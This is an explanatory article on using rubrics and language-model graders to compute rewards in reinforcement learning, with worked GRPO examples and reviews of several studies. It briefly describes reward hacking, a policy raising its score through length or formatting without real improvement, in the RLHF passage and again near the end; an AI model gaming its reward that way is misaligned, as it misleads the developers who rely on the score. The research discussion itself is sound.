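# Rubric criteria for language-model graders in reinforcement learning, and the subjectivity that remains

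## What is a rubric, and why use one to train a language model?

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. Developers also use them to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. During training, a second language model, the grader, checks whether the first model's text meets each criterion. A formula combines the results into one score, and training pushes the first model towards text that scores higher. Developers use this method mostly for tasks in which no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice or writing a research report.

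### Reinforcement learning in brief

A language model first learns to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model, known as the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response. The response receives a numerical score, the reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

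Many developers run this cycle with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt and the update reinforces those that scored above the group's average. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 responses for each prompt. If all 16 earn the same reward, none is above the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The reward therefore has to separate better responses from worse ones, and for the right reasons, because the policy has little else to learn from at this stage.

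### Where rewards came from before rubrics

The most dependable reward comes from a program that checks the response. For a math problem, the program compares the final answer with a known solution; for code, it runs tests. The response gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Checking answers with a program works only for a narrow range of tasks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, gives mathematics and competition coding as examples of checkable tasks, and writing a research report as one that usually is not. Even where a program can check the answer, a developer may want to reward more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions style, consistency and the length of the reasoning. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring and feedback, points out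 that a pass-or-fail check is too coarse for open-ended writing.

One question that Gunjal and colleagues used to train their policy shows why a simple program can't grade some responses well. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer, which the researchers treated as correct, recommends about 150 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts). A program that searched each response for "150 mEq" would pass a response that mentioned the figure only to reject it. It also couldn't tell whether the response had explained why the patient should not get the full calculated amount, 780 mEq, immediately.

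An alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to a large number of these choices, and the model predicts how much people would like a new response. This works for any kind of text, including answers to the bicarbonate question. But the comparisons are costly, and the reward model picks up whatever happened to correlate with people's choices. Gunjal and colleagues name response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. If longer responses tended to win, the policy can raise its reward by writing longer responses. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

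Shan and Shao (2026) object in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a reward model's single score makes it hard to understand why a response was rated high or low. In medicine, a rater without clinical training could also easily prefer a fluent response with the wrong dose.

More recently, developers have used a capable language model as a grader. They show it the prompt and the response, ask for an overall rating, commonly from 1 to 10, and use that rating as the reward. This requires no new human comparisons, and the grader already has some medical knowledge. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, compares three sources of reward, which Z.ai combines. Rewards from fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that score the outcome give steady signals but are easier to hack.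 Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to hack, but their scores vary more.

An overall score doesn't show the basis for it. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize such scores for collapsing many qualities into one coarse signal. Suppose the grader gives a response to the bicarbonate question a 6. The response may give the right dose without any caution, or the wrong dose in an excellent explanation. The grader alone determined how to weigh these qualities, and it may weigh them differently on the next response. Some developers also show the grader a reference answer, which helps with the facts but still leaves the weighting to the grader.

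### Several criteria in place of one question

With a rubric, the trade-off is made beforehand and in writing. Each item in the rubric is a criterion, which the grader judges separately. The grader's decision on a criterion is a verdict, which in most systems is either met or not met. Each criterion also has a weight, a number that says how much it counts, and a negative weight can mark a fault. Chen and colleagues also require that the criteria be independent and that different graders be able to reproduce the verdicts. Many actual rubrics fall short of these requirements, so they are best read as aims.

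For the bicarbonate question, the single question would be something like "How good is this response, from 1 to 10?" In its place the training data of Gunjal and colleagues has seven criteria, which OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote with the reference answer in front of it. In shortened form they are:

| Criterion | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
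| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains that the first dose corrects only part of the deficit, to avoid overcorrection | Important | 4 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq before adjusting the dose for safety | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
| Mentions that the base deficit of −40 indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
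| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

Most of these criteria are easier to judge than the quality of the whole response. A grader needs little medical knowledge to check whether a response recommends about 150 mEq, since the task is mostly reading. In the simplest scheme, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Gunjal and colleagues describe the method as a middle ground between right-or-wrong checks and preference rankings, and they note that checking a response with a program is a special case of the method, in which the rubric has one criterion.

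The list also contains decisions that someone had to make, in this case GPT-4o. For example, applying the formula counts for as much as recommending the safe dose. One doctor might give another on a ward a terse response that names the right dose and explains why to stop at a partial correction. That response would meet only two of the six criteria with positive weights. It may be a poor response for a student but the better one in an emergency, yet this rubric scores it below a response with a worked calculation, whoever is asking.

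Some judgement also remains in the verdicts. The grader still has to decide whether 130 mEq is "about 150", or how much a response must say to count as explaining something. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that a rubric extends training to open-ended tasks, but that the reward then depends strongly on the quality of the grader. The reward depends just as much on the criteria, because a grader that applies all seven perfectly will still reward the wrong thing if they are the wrong criteria.

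### History

Rubrics come from educational measurement. Holistic marking gives an essay one overall grade, while analytic marking gives separate marks for qualities such as argument, organisation and language. Chen and colleagues apply this distinction to language models and add an atomic form, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition and the grader decides whether a response has some feature, not how much of it. The bicarbonate rubric is atomic. Chen and colleagues treat the holistic grade as a forerunner of the rubric, not a full rubric, because it doesn't split quality into parts.

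In AI, the first graders to work rule by rule were people. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a dialogue system called Sparrow with a list of written rules. It asked human raters which response they preferred and whether a conversation had broken a particular rule. The same year Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback guided by written principles. Shan and Shao credit it with pioneering that use of explicit principles. OpenAI followed in 2024 with Rule Based Rewards, which let developers combine rules written in ordinary language and fed those rules directly into the reward during safety training.

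The principles of Constitutional AI were general, and the same set applied to every prompt. Shan and Shao describe such a constitution as a prior, a probability distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, and a prompt-specific rubric as the result of conditioning on that prompt. This is mainly a way to sort the methods, since they acknowledge that systems like that of Gunjal and colleagues produce one fixed list per prompt and no probabilities. The distinction still matters in practice, because a principle such as "give accurate medical information" can cover every medical prompt but leaves the grader to work out the right dose, which a list written for one patient can state.

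Prompt-specific rubrics spread in 2025, first as a way to test models. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, a language model graded responses using about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Gunjal and colleagues then used such rubrics as the reward in training. Human experts had written few of them, so the researchers had language models write rubrics, mostly from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did better when trained with these rubrics than when trained on a grader's overall scores. Other researchers were developing checklists for training at the same time, but often used them to build pairs of better and worse responses for a model to learn from, rather than to compute a reward for each new response.

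### What developers report about their own training

Two Chinese developers have described using rubrics to train their main models. Moonshot AI used them in two ways for Kimi K2, released in 2025. To produce examples of an AI agent using software tools, it attaches a rubric to each simulated task, and a grader keeps only the attempts that satisfy it. Here the rubric filters training data rather than supplying a reward. In reinforcement learning, for tasks such as creative writing, K2 grades its own responses by comparing them in pairs under several rubrics. Some rubrics express general values for the assistant, some discourage reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. This scheme is looser than the one in the table above, because the grader ranks whole responses with the criteria in view and may weigh most of the criteria against its own judgment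 of quality. To keep that judgment from drifting, Moonshot also trains the grader on tasks with checkable answers.

DeepSeek went further and gave up conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It replaced them with rubric-based training data and a language-model grader. Here too, the policy and the grader are the same network, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek says the scoring is highly robust and the method needs only a small set of human annotations, but in describing the method it gives no figures for either claim and does not explain how it combines the verdicts. The rubrics shape the released model indirectly, because DeepSeek first trains specialist models with reinforcement learning, then uses more than ten of them as teachers for the final model.

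These are companies' accounts of their own products, so they are better evidence that rubric rewards are used at large scale than of how well the rewards work. Also, not every language-model grader uses a rubric. Z.ai's *GLM-5* describes graders that produce "scalar or structured evaluations". The structure could be a list of criteria, but the wording fits other formats equally well.

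## How do verdicts on separate criteria become one reward?

A grader that applies a rubric produces a list of verdicts, but reinforcement learning needs one number for each response. Most researchers get that number from a weighted sum. The choices made in setting up the sum affect what the policy learns. For example, a modest change to one weight can make training favour a dangerous response over a safe one.

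### One training step

Take an invented example. A user on lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. The policy writes four responses, fewer than the 8 or 16 in the experiments described below. The grader judges each response against four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
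| A. Says that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect | +5 | met | met | not met | not met |
| B. Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | +3 | met | met | not met | not met |
| C. Uses plain language | +2 | not met | met | met | not met |
| D. Recommends a dose without asking about kidney disease | −4 | not met | met | not met | not met |

Response 1 gives sound advice in heavy jargon. Response 2 gives the same advice in plain language but recommends a dose without asking about kidney disease, which can make this combination of drugs dangerous. Response 3 is clear but contains nothing useful, and response 4 is blank.

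Adding up the weights gives the four responses 8, 6, 2 and 0 points. Because rubrics differ in length and in their weights, researchers usually rescale the points. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, divide them by the total of the positive weights:

reward = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The positive weights in the example add up to 10, so the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Gunjal and colleagues call this kind of calculation explicit aggregation.

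GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the response is above or below the rest of its group. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, give the usual formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. In the example, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the advantages are about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26.

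The step ends with an update that makes a response's tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO keeps these changes small by giving no further credit for a change in a token's probability once the change passes a set ratio, and by penalising the policy for drifting far from a fixed reference model.

All the tokens in a response share one advantage. Response 2 has an advantage of 0.63, so the update makes its whole text more likely, including the careless dose. The penalty of 4 points put it behind response 1, but its other merits kept its points above the group's average. Only a penalty of more than 6.67 points would have brought it below the average and made the update discourage it. Over many steps the policy can still learn to leave the dose out, because a response without it scores higher than an otherwise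 identical response with it.

Under a weighted sum, a criterion also has no effect on the update when every response in the group gets the same verdict. If all four responses had used plain language, criterion C would have added 2 points to each without changing the differences between them. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy, received the same verdict for every response in a group.

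### Counting faults

Researchers disagree about whether a response should earn credit for avoiding a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it credit. In their formula, a response earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets, plus the size of each negative weight whose fault it avoids. They divide the result by the total of all the weights with the minus signs removed. In the ibuprofen example this comes to (points + 4) / 14:

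| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Points / 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (Points + 4) / 14 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Advantage under either formula | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |

The blank response now scores 0.29 because it recommends no dose. This does not affect the update, because both formulas add a constant to the points and divide by another constant, and those constants are the same for every response in the group. Yazdani and colleagues prove that shifting and rescaling the points in this way leaves the advantages unchanged, provided that ε is negligible.

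The choice does matter when someone uses the reward without that comparison. Under the second formula, a model that always stayed silent would average 29% on a test made of rubrics like this one. A developer who keeps only responses above a fixed score would also need a different threshold. If the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, response 1 gets an advantage of 0.40 under the first formula but only 0.29 under the second, so prompts with heavy penalties would influence training less under the second. One benefit of the second formula is that its rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Under the first, a response that only recommended the careless dose would get −0.4.

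A grader can also easily misread what "met" means when a criterion describes a fault. Zhang and colleagues instruct the grader to decide whether the described behaviour is present, not whether the response is good. For instance, an accurate response does not meet the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information". Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase their pitfall criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting one earns credit.

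Their published examples don't follow that rule consistently. The pitfall in a rubric about the solubility of boric acid describes good behaviour (the answer must not assume that a rule for ionic compounds applies). The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault (the response does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection). Unless the researchers reworded it before training, a grader that read it literally would have given credit for leaving the risks out. In one test, removing the pitfall criteria left the trained model's score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest this is because language models are poor at guessing which mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording could also be part of the explanation.

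### What the weights decide

Responses 1 and 2 differ only on criteria C and D. Response 2 gains points for plain language but loses 4 for the careless dose. Response 1 therefore scores higher when plain language has a weight of 2, but response 2 scores higher if someone raises that weight above 4. At a weight of 5, the four responses score 8, 9, 5 and 0, and their advantages are about 0.71, 1.00, −0.14 and −1.57. Training would then reinforce the response with the careless dose more than any other, even though the grader had made no error.

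One argument for the higher weight is that a warning in jargon is of little use to a patient who can't follow it. The trade-off is a value judgement, and whoever sets the weights makes it for every user who asks a similar question.

Training does not always use the weights printed in a dataset. For explicit aggregation, Gunjal and colleagues ignored the printed weights and assigned a fixed weight to each label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. This raised the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric from one fifth of an essential criterion's weight to nine tenths.

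On average, such choices may matter less than the example suggests. When the same researchers removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on a set of medical conversations, compared with 37.2% with the labels. They describe the differences as minimal. But few rubrics weigh a safety fault against a matter of style, and the effect on those few can easily go unnoticed in an average over a thousand prompts.

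### Leaving the weighing to the grader

The alternative is implicit aggregation, in which the grader sees all the criteria at once and returns one number instead of a verdict on each. Gunjal and colleagues show the grader the prompt, the response and the criteria with their importance labels, and ask it to rate from 1 to 10 how well the response satisfies the criteria overall. They then rescale the rating to lie between 0 and 1.

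A grader that gives one overall score can make judgements that a weighted sum can't express. It could decide that a careless dose spoils response 2 entirely, however clear the rest is, and give the response a score of 2. In a weighted sum, each criterion contributes the same amount whatever else the response contains, so a developer would have to give one fault a very large negative weight to make it outweigh everything else.

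But the number, like any overall score, doesn't show why the grader chose it. A 7 for response 2 could mean that the grader missed the dose or that it considered the dose minor. A scale of ten whole numbers also guarantees ties in a group of 16 responses. Gunjal and colleagues say the choice depends on the application. They consider fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune, and in their experiments the implicit version trained the stronger policy overall.

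### Yes-or-no verdicts or ratings

A developer can also keep the criteria separate but ask the grader to rate each one. If a response says vaguely that ibuprofen "may interact" with lisinopril, a grader limited to yes or no must give it all 5 points for criterion A or none. A rating of 4 out of 10 would earn it 2 of the 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two formats by training two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions. They trained each policy separately with a weak grader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the trained policies on four test sets, which made 16 comparisons.

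With yes-or-no verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs of responses to the same prompt had identical rewards, and all eight responses tied in 3% to 8% of groups. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting and led to a higher average test score in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger grader.

Ten out of 16 is weak evidence on its own, because a fair coin tossed 16 times comes up heads at least ten times in almost a quarter of cases. Many of the differences were also small compared with the variation between repeated runs. For example, Qwen3-1.7B with the stronger grader went from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations. The same policy and grader showed one of the clearer gains on ResearchQA, a set of questions drawn from academic survey articles, where the score rose from 0.557 to 0.589. In a follow-up with a policy of 7 billion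 parameters, ratings did better on three of four test sets, but that comparison used only the best checkpoint, or saved version, of each run.

Zhang and colleagues measured the graders' accuracy by comparing their output with that of three stronger models. Ratings agreed with the stronger models less often than yes-or-no verdicts did in all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B, but more often in three of the four with the weak grader. The two measures aren't quite equivalent, since a rating one point away from the stronger models' average counts as 90% right, while a wrong yes-or-no verdict counts as completely wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still trained better policies with ratings in most comparisons, despite its lower measured accuracy, probably because the ratings separated responses that a yes-or-no verdict would have treated as equal.

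But breaking a tie is useful only if the difference is real. Suppose four responses would tie, except that the grader gives one an extra rating point for plain language. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is very small here, so the favoured response gets an advantage of about 1.73. That is higher than the 1.26 that response 1 got for being better on two substantial criteria. If the extra point is noise, the policy gets a large update for no reason, whereas coarse verdicts would have left the group tied and the policy unchanged.

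### One call per criterion or one for all

Judging each criterion in a separate call to the grader takes 120 calls for a prompt with 16 responses and an average of 7.5 criteria, as in the data of Gunjal and colleagues. A batched grader, which receives the whole rubric and returns a list of verdicts, takes 16 calls, one per response. Batching differs from implicit aggregation because the verdicts remain separate and a formula still combines them.

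In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, batching led to a higher test score in only six of 16 comparisons. It made verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings, most of all with the weak grader. When that grader judged Qwen3-1.7B's responses to scientific questions, the share of groups in which every response tied rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, so about a third of the prompts gave the policy no training signal. With GPT-OSS-20B, the share rose only from 4.3% to 7.6%.

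Part of the problem was that the weak grader became more lenient when it judged the criteria together. It accepted more criteria at every position in the list, but the increase was much larger in the early and middle positions than near the end, so the order of the criteria affected the reward. GPT-OSS-20B's judgments changed much less. In the follow-up with the larger policy, which used a 7-billion-parameter grader, batched judging did better on two test sets and separate judging on two others. Batching to save money seems reasonable with a capable grader but risky with a small one, even though developers usually choose small graders for the same reason.

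### Estimating quality instead of adding points

A weighted sum also discards information. The four ibuprofen criteria can produce 16 patterns of verdicts but only 13 different totals. For example, a response that meets only A earns 5 points, and so does one that meets only B and C. Yazdani and colleagues propose Rubric Response Theory, which replaces the sum with a statistical estimate of quality. They adapt it from item response theory, a method for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty.

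The method assumes that each response has one hidden quality, z, and that the chance of meeting any criterion rises with it:

probability of meeting criterion j = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ determines how steeply that chance rises around this point. When a criterion describes a fault, a response meets it by avoiding the fault. A small neural network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the prompt and the text of the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior that makes extreme values less likely. After each step, the method updates the network with the new verdicts, because criteria become easier as the policy improves.

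Meeting one more criterion, with the other verdicts unchanged, always raises this reward. But the reward does not use the assigned weights, so the order of mixed patterns can change, depending on how common a fault is rather than how much harm it could do. Suppose that all four ibuprofen criteria have a discrimination of 1, that A, B and C have a difficulty of 0, and that the prior is a standard normal distribution. If avoiding the careless dose is easy, with a difficulty of −1, 84% of average responses avoid it. The estimated quality is then 0.34 for response 1 and 0.24 for response 2, because a good response would rarely make such a basic mistake. If avoiding it is hard, with a difficulty of 1, only 16% of average responses avoid it. The estimates become 0.65 and 0.67, which puts response 2 ahead, because a mistake that most responses make is weak evidence of poor quality.

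Yazdani and colleagues restrict the method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared quality, and they suggest that a version with several qualities could handle explicit trade-offs. The ibuprofen rubric arguably contains such a trade-off, between clarity and safety. The method also assumes that, for responses of equal quality, the verdict on one criterion doesn't help predict the verdict on another. When they checked, the estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. The rest was mostly between criteria with similar wording. Overlapping criteria are also a problem for a weighted sum. For example, the bicarbonate rubric gives 5 points for applying a formula and 3 more for showing the same calculation.

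With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method increased the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over a weighted sum, averaged across four datasets. On the medium and harder criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. However, the researchers ran each training condition only once. On two other policies, the average differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, so it is unclear whether the method generally trains a better model. POW3R, an existing method that keeps human weights but adjusts them by how much the verdicts vary within the group, achieved about half the gain on Qwen3.5-4B.

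The stronger argument for the method is that it reduces grading, the slowest part of every timed training step. A verdict is most informative when a response has about an even chance of meeting the criterion. The method therefore picks the criterion that should reveal most about the current group of responses, has the grader judge them on it, updates its estimates of their quality and picks the next. A policy trained with half of the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of one trained on a weighted sum of all of them. When the weighted sum used a random half of the criteria, the score fell by 2.3 points. The method shortened each training step by 24% to 29% in medicine and science.

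The same selection could be dangerous for criteria about rare but serious faults. If nearly every response avoids the careless dose, checking criterion D is expected to reveal little, so it comes late in the order. The grader may then never apply it to the one response that has the fault.

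## Does grading by criteria work better than asking for one overall score?

In most direct comparisons, policies trained on rubric scores do better than those trained on a grader's overall scores. There is less evidence that rubrics bring a grader closer to people's judgement. In one study, lawyers recognised better work more often when they chose between two documents than when they used a rubric. Rubrics have the separate advantage of making scores easier to inspect, but the rubric method that trained the strongest policy loses most of it.

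### The Rubrics as Rewards experiment

Gunjal and colleagues compared five rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on their medical and scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They had asked for 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, so the average of 7.5 suggests that most rubrics stayed near the minimum. The researchers kept the policy and the grader the same and changed what the grader saw and what it returned:

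| Reward | What the grader sees besides the prompt and response | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Nothing | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Overall score with reference | A reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Generic rubric | The same four criteria for every prompt | A verdict on each criterion |
| Prompt-specific rubric, explicit | Criteria written for this prompt | A verdict on each criterion |
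| Prompt-specific rubric, implicit | Criteria written for this prompt | One rating from 1 to 10 |

Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They report that the best rubric version beat the plain overall score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain over a baseline score of 30% would bring it to about 39%.

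Training with the generic rubric produced a weaker policy than training with the prompt-specific ones. The generic rubric's four criteria are correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness, so a grader scoring an answer to the earlier bicarbonate question would still have to determine the right dose itself. Chen and colleagues report that question-specific rubrics also far outperform generic ones in evaluation. Dividing "good" into four general qualities therefore seems to help much less than telling the grader what a good response to the particular prompt contains.

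The implicit version did best overall, which suggests that the gain did not come from judging each criterion separately. It used the same 1-to-10 scale and the same number of grader calls as the plain overall score, and differed mainly in giving the grader the list of criteria. A stronger model had written that list from a reference answer, so it gave GPT-4o-mini information it might not have had otherwise.

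In a second experiment, the researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained on plain overall scores reached 23.9%. When the grader also saw a reference answer, the policy reached 31.7%, and with a rubric written from the reference answer it reached 35.9%. The reference answer alone therefore produced almost two thirds of the 12-point gain. A rubric written without a reference answer produced a similar improvement, to 32.0%, though it too came from a stronger model than the grader. Anyone who already has good reference answers can therefore expect a smaller benefit from rubrics than the headline figure.

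On exam questions, criteria may not help if the grader already has the official answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six language-model graders mark answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. On 12 of the questions, he compared three conditions: the full marking scheme, the official answer without the criteria, and neither. He measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between answers rather than from differences between graders. Reliability was 0.880 with the full scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

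Lin measured whether graders agree with each other, and no human marked the answers. A list of criteria also can add the least to the grading of questions with an official answer. On the essays, which had no official answer, none of the three conditions separated the six writers by more than 0.04 of full marks.

### Do rubrics help small graders more?

Gunjal and colleagues also trained medical policies with four different graders, with and without rubrics:

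| Grader | Policy's score with overall ratings | Policy's score with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

The smallest grader gained the most, which fits the idea that a rubric supplies knowledge the grader lacks. But the 14-billion-parameter grader gained almost nothing, while GPT-4o-mini, which trained the best policy with rubrics, had the second-largest gain. It is therefore safer to conclude that a rubric can substantially help a weak grader than that its value falls steadily as graders improve.

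Lin's results support part of this. With the full marking scheme, cheaper models gave nearly the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation. Without the official answer, graders that put more effort into reasoning stayed closer to their full-scheme scores. However, his cheaper models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which are far more capable than a model with 7 billion parameters.

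### Is the gain practice for the test?

HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so it rewards covering many separate points, which rubric training also teaches. A rubric-trained policy could therefore score higher on this test without giving patients better advice. The policy trained on overall scores did not practice covering points in this way. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, but both policies had the same opportunity to learn its preferences.

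One result counts against a narrow version of this objection, that the advantage comes mainly from familiarity with the test's style of rubric. If that were so, a policy trained with some of HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics should have done best, but it scored 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% of the policy trained on machine-written rubrics. The broader objection still stands, because both kinds of rubric reward coverage.

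The gain on GPQA-Diamond avoids the problem, because a response is correct if it picks the right option. But the gain is small. For a baseline that answered 35% of the questions correctly, a relative gain of 7% would be about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers averaged ten runs with the answer options in different orders, but all ten tested the same trained policy. The runs therefore show how much the order of the options matters, but they don't show whether repeating the training would produce the same gain.

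### The same grader with and without a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. The study took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct used several responses of varying quality to write a checklist of the ways a response could fail, with a weight for each item.

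The same model then rated two responses from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 25 times on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged in the program's result too. They trained the policy with direct preference optimization, which makes the better response in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Unlike in GRPO, the policy doesn't write new responses as it improves.

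For comparison, the same 72-billion-parameter grader gave 25 overall ratings per response with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist. The researchers also trained a policy with Skywork, a leading reward model. In the table, the first three tests measure how well a model follows specific instructions, and the last two measure how often its responses beat those of GPT-4:

| Test | Before training | Overall score | Checklist | Skywork |
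|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

The checklist policy beat the overall-score policy on every test. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval results in the last two rows matter most for the practice objection, because those tests compare whole responses without a checklist. Training on overall scores made the policy worse than before, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. The grader's scores for translations of a greeting into Spanish suggest why. Without a checklist, it gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages, but with a checklist it gave them 95.2 and 0.

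Two other differences could account for part of the gain. The checklist method also used programs, although without them it still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, compared with 70.3 for overall scores. The researchers also kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, which requires a separate rating for each item. Each checklist combined its specific items with one general item, on whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context. The researchers added this item because the policy in early experiments sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

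The study's title overstates the results in its table. Skywork did better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, but it made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. Checklists were the only method that improved all five results, so they were the more dependable choice here, though not always the strongest. Grading with them also took a lot of computation, about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

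### A training run without a comparison

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present an open-source toolkit for rubric grading and use it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with about seven criteria written by experts, and kept a fifth of the prompts for validation. Grading the responses with Gemini-3-Flash cost about $12 in total.

The average score on the 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But the researchers measured ten checkpoints on these prompts and reported the best one, and they acknowledge that they had no separate test set. The highest of ten noisy scores will tend to exceed the starting score even if training changed nothing. When the researchers generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be chance. Scores on IFEval also rose slightly, but the increase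 was not statistically significant.

Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet. This is plausible for a small model, because a reward can teach it the requested format but can't easily teach it a fact that never appears in its responses. The run had no baseline trained on overall scores, so it isn't evidence that rubrics work better. It does show that the average score can rise while some criteria remain unmet. A policy can even [improve under its rubric while people or graders without the rubric judge its responses to be worse].

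### Do rubrics agree better with people?

Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics bring graders closer to human preferences. They took about 3,000 clinician-approved HealthBench answers and used OpenAI's o3 to write a worse version of each. They counted a grader as correct if it rated the original higher. Rubrics made every grader more accurate and helped the small ones most. However, no human chose between two ordinary responses in this test. The rubrics may also have been based on the approved answers, in which case they would list the points that the worse versions had lost.

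Viswanathan and colleagues found that checklist scores were less accurate than Skywork's on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one is marked as better. On the harder chat questions, checklist scores picked the better response 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork. On safety, the figures were 71.4% and 93.0%. Yet training with checklists produced the better policy on three of their five tests. A scorer can therefore agree less often with preference labels and still be more useful in training.

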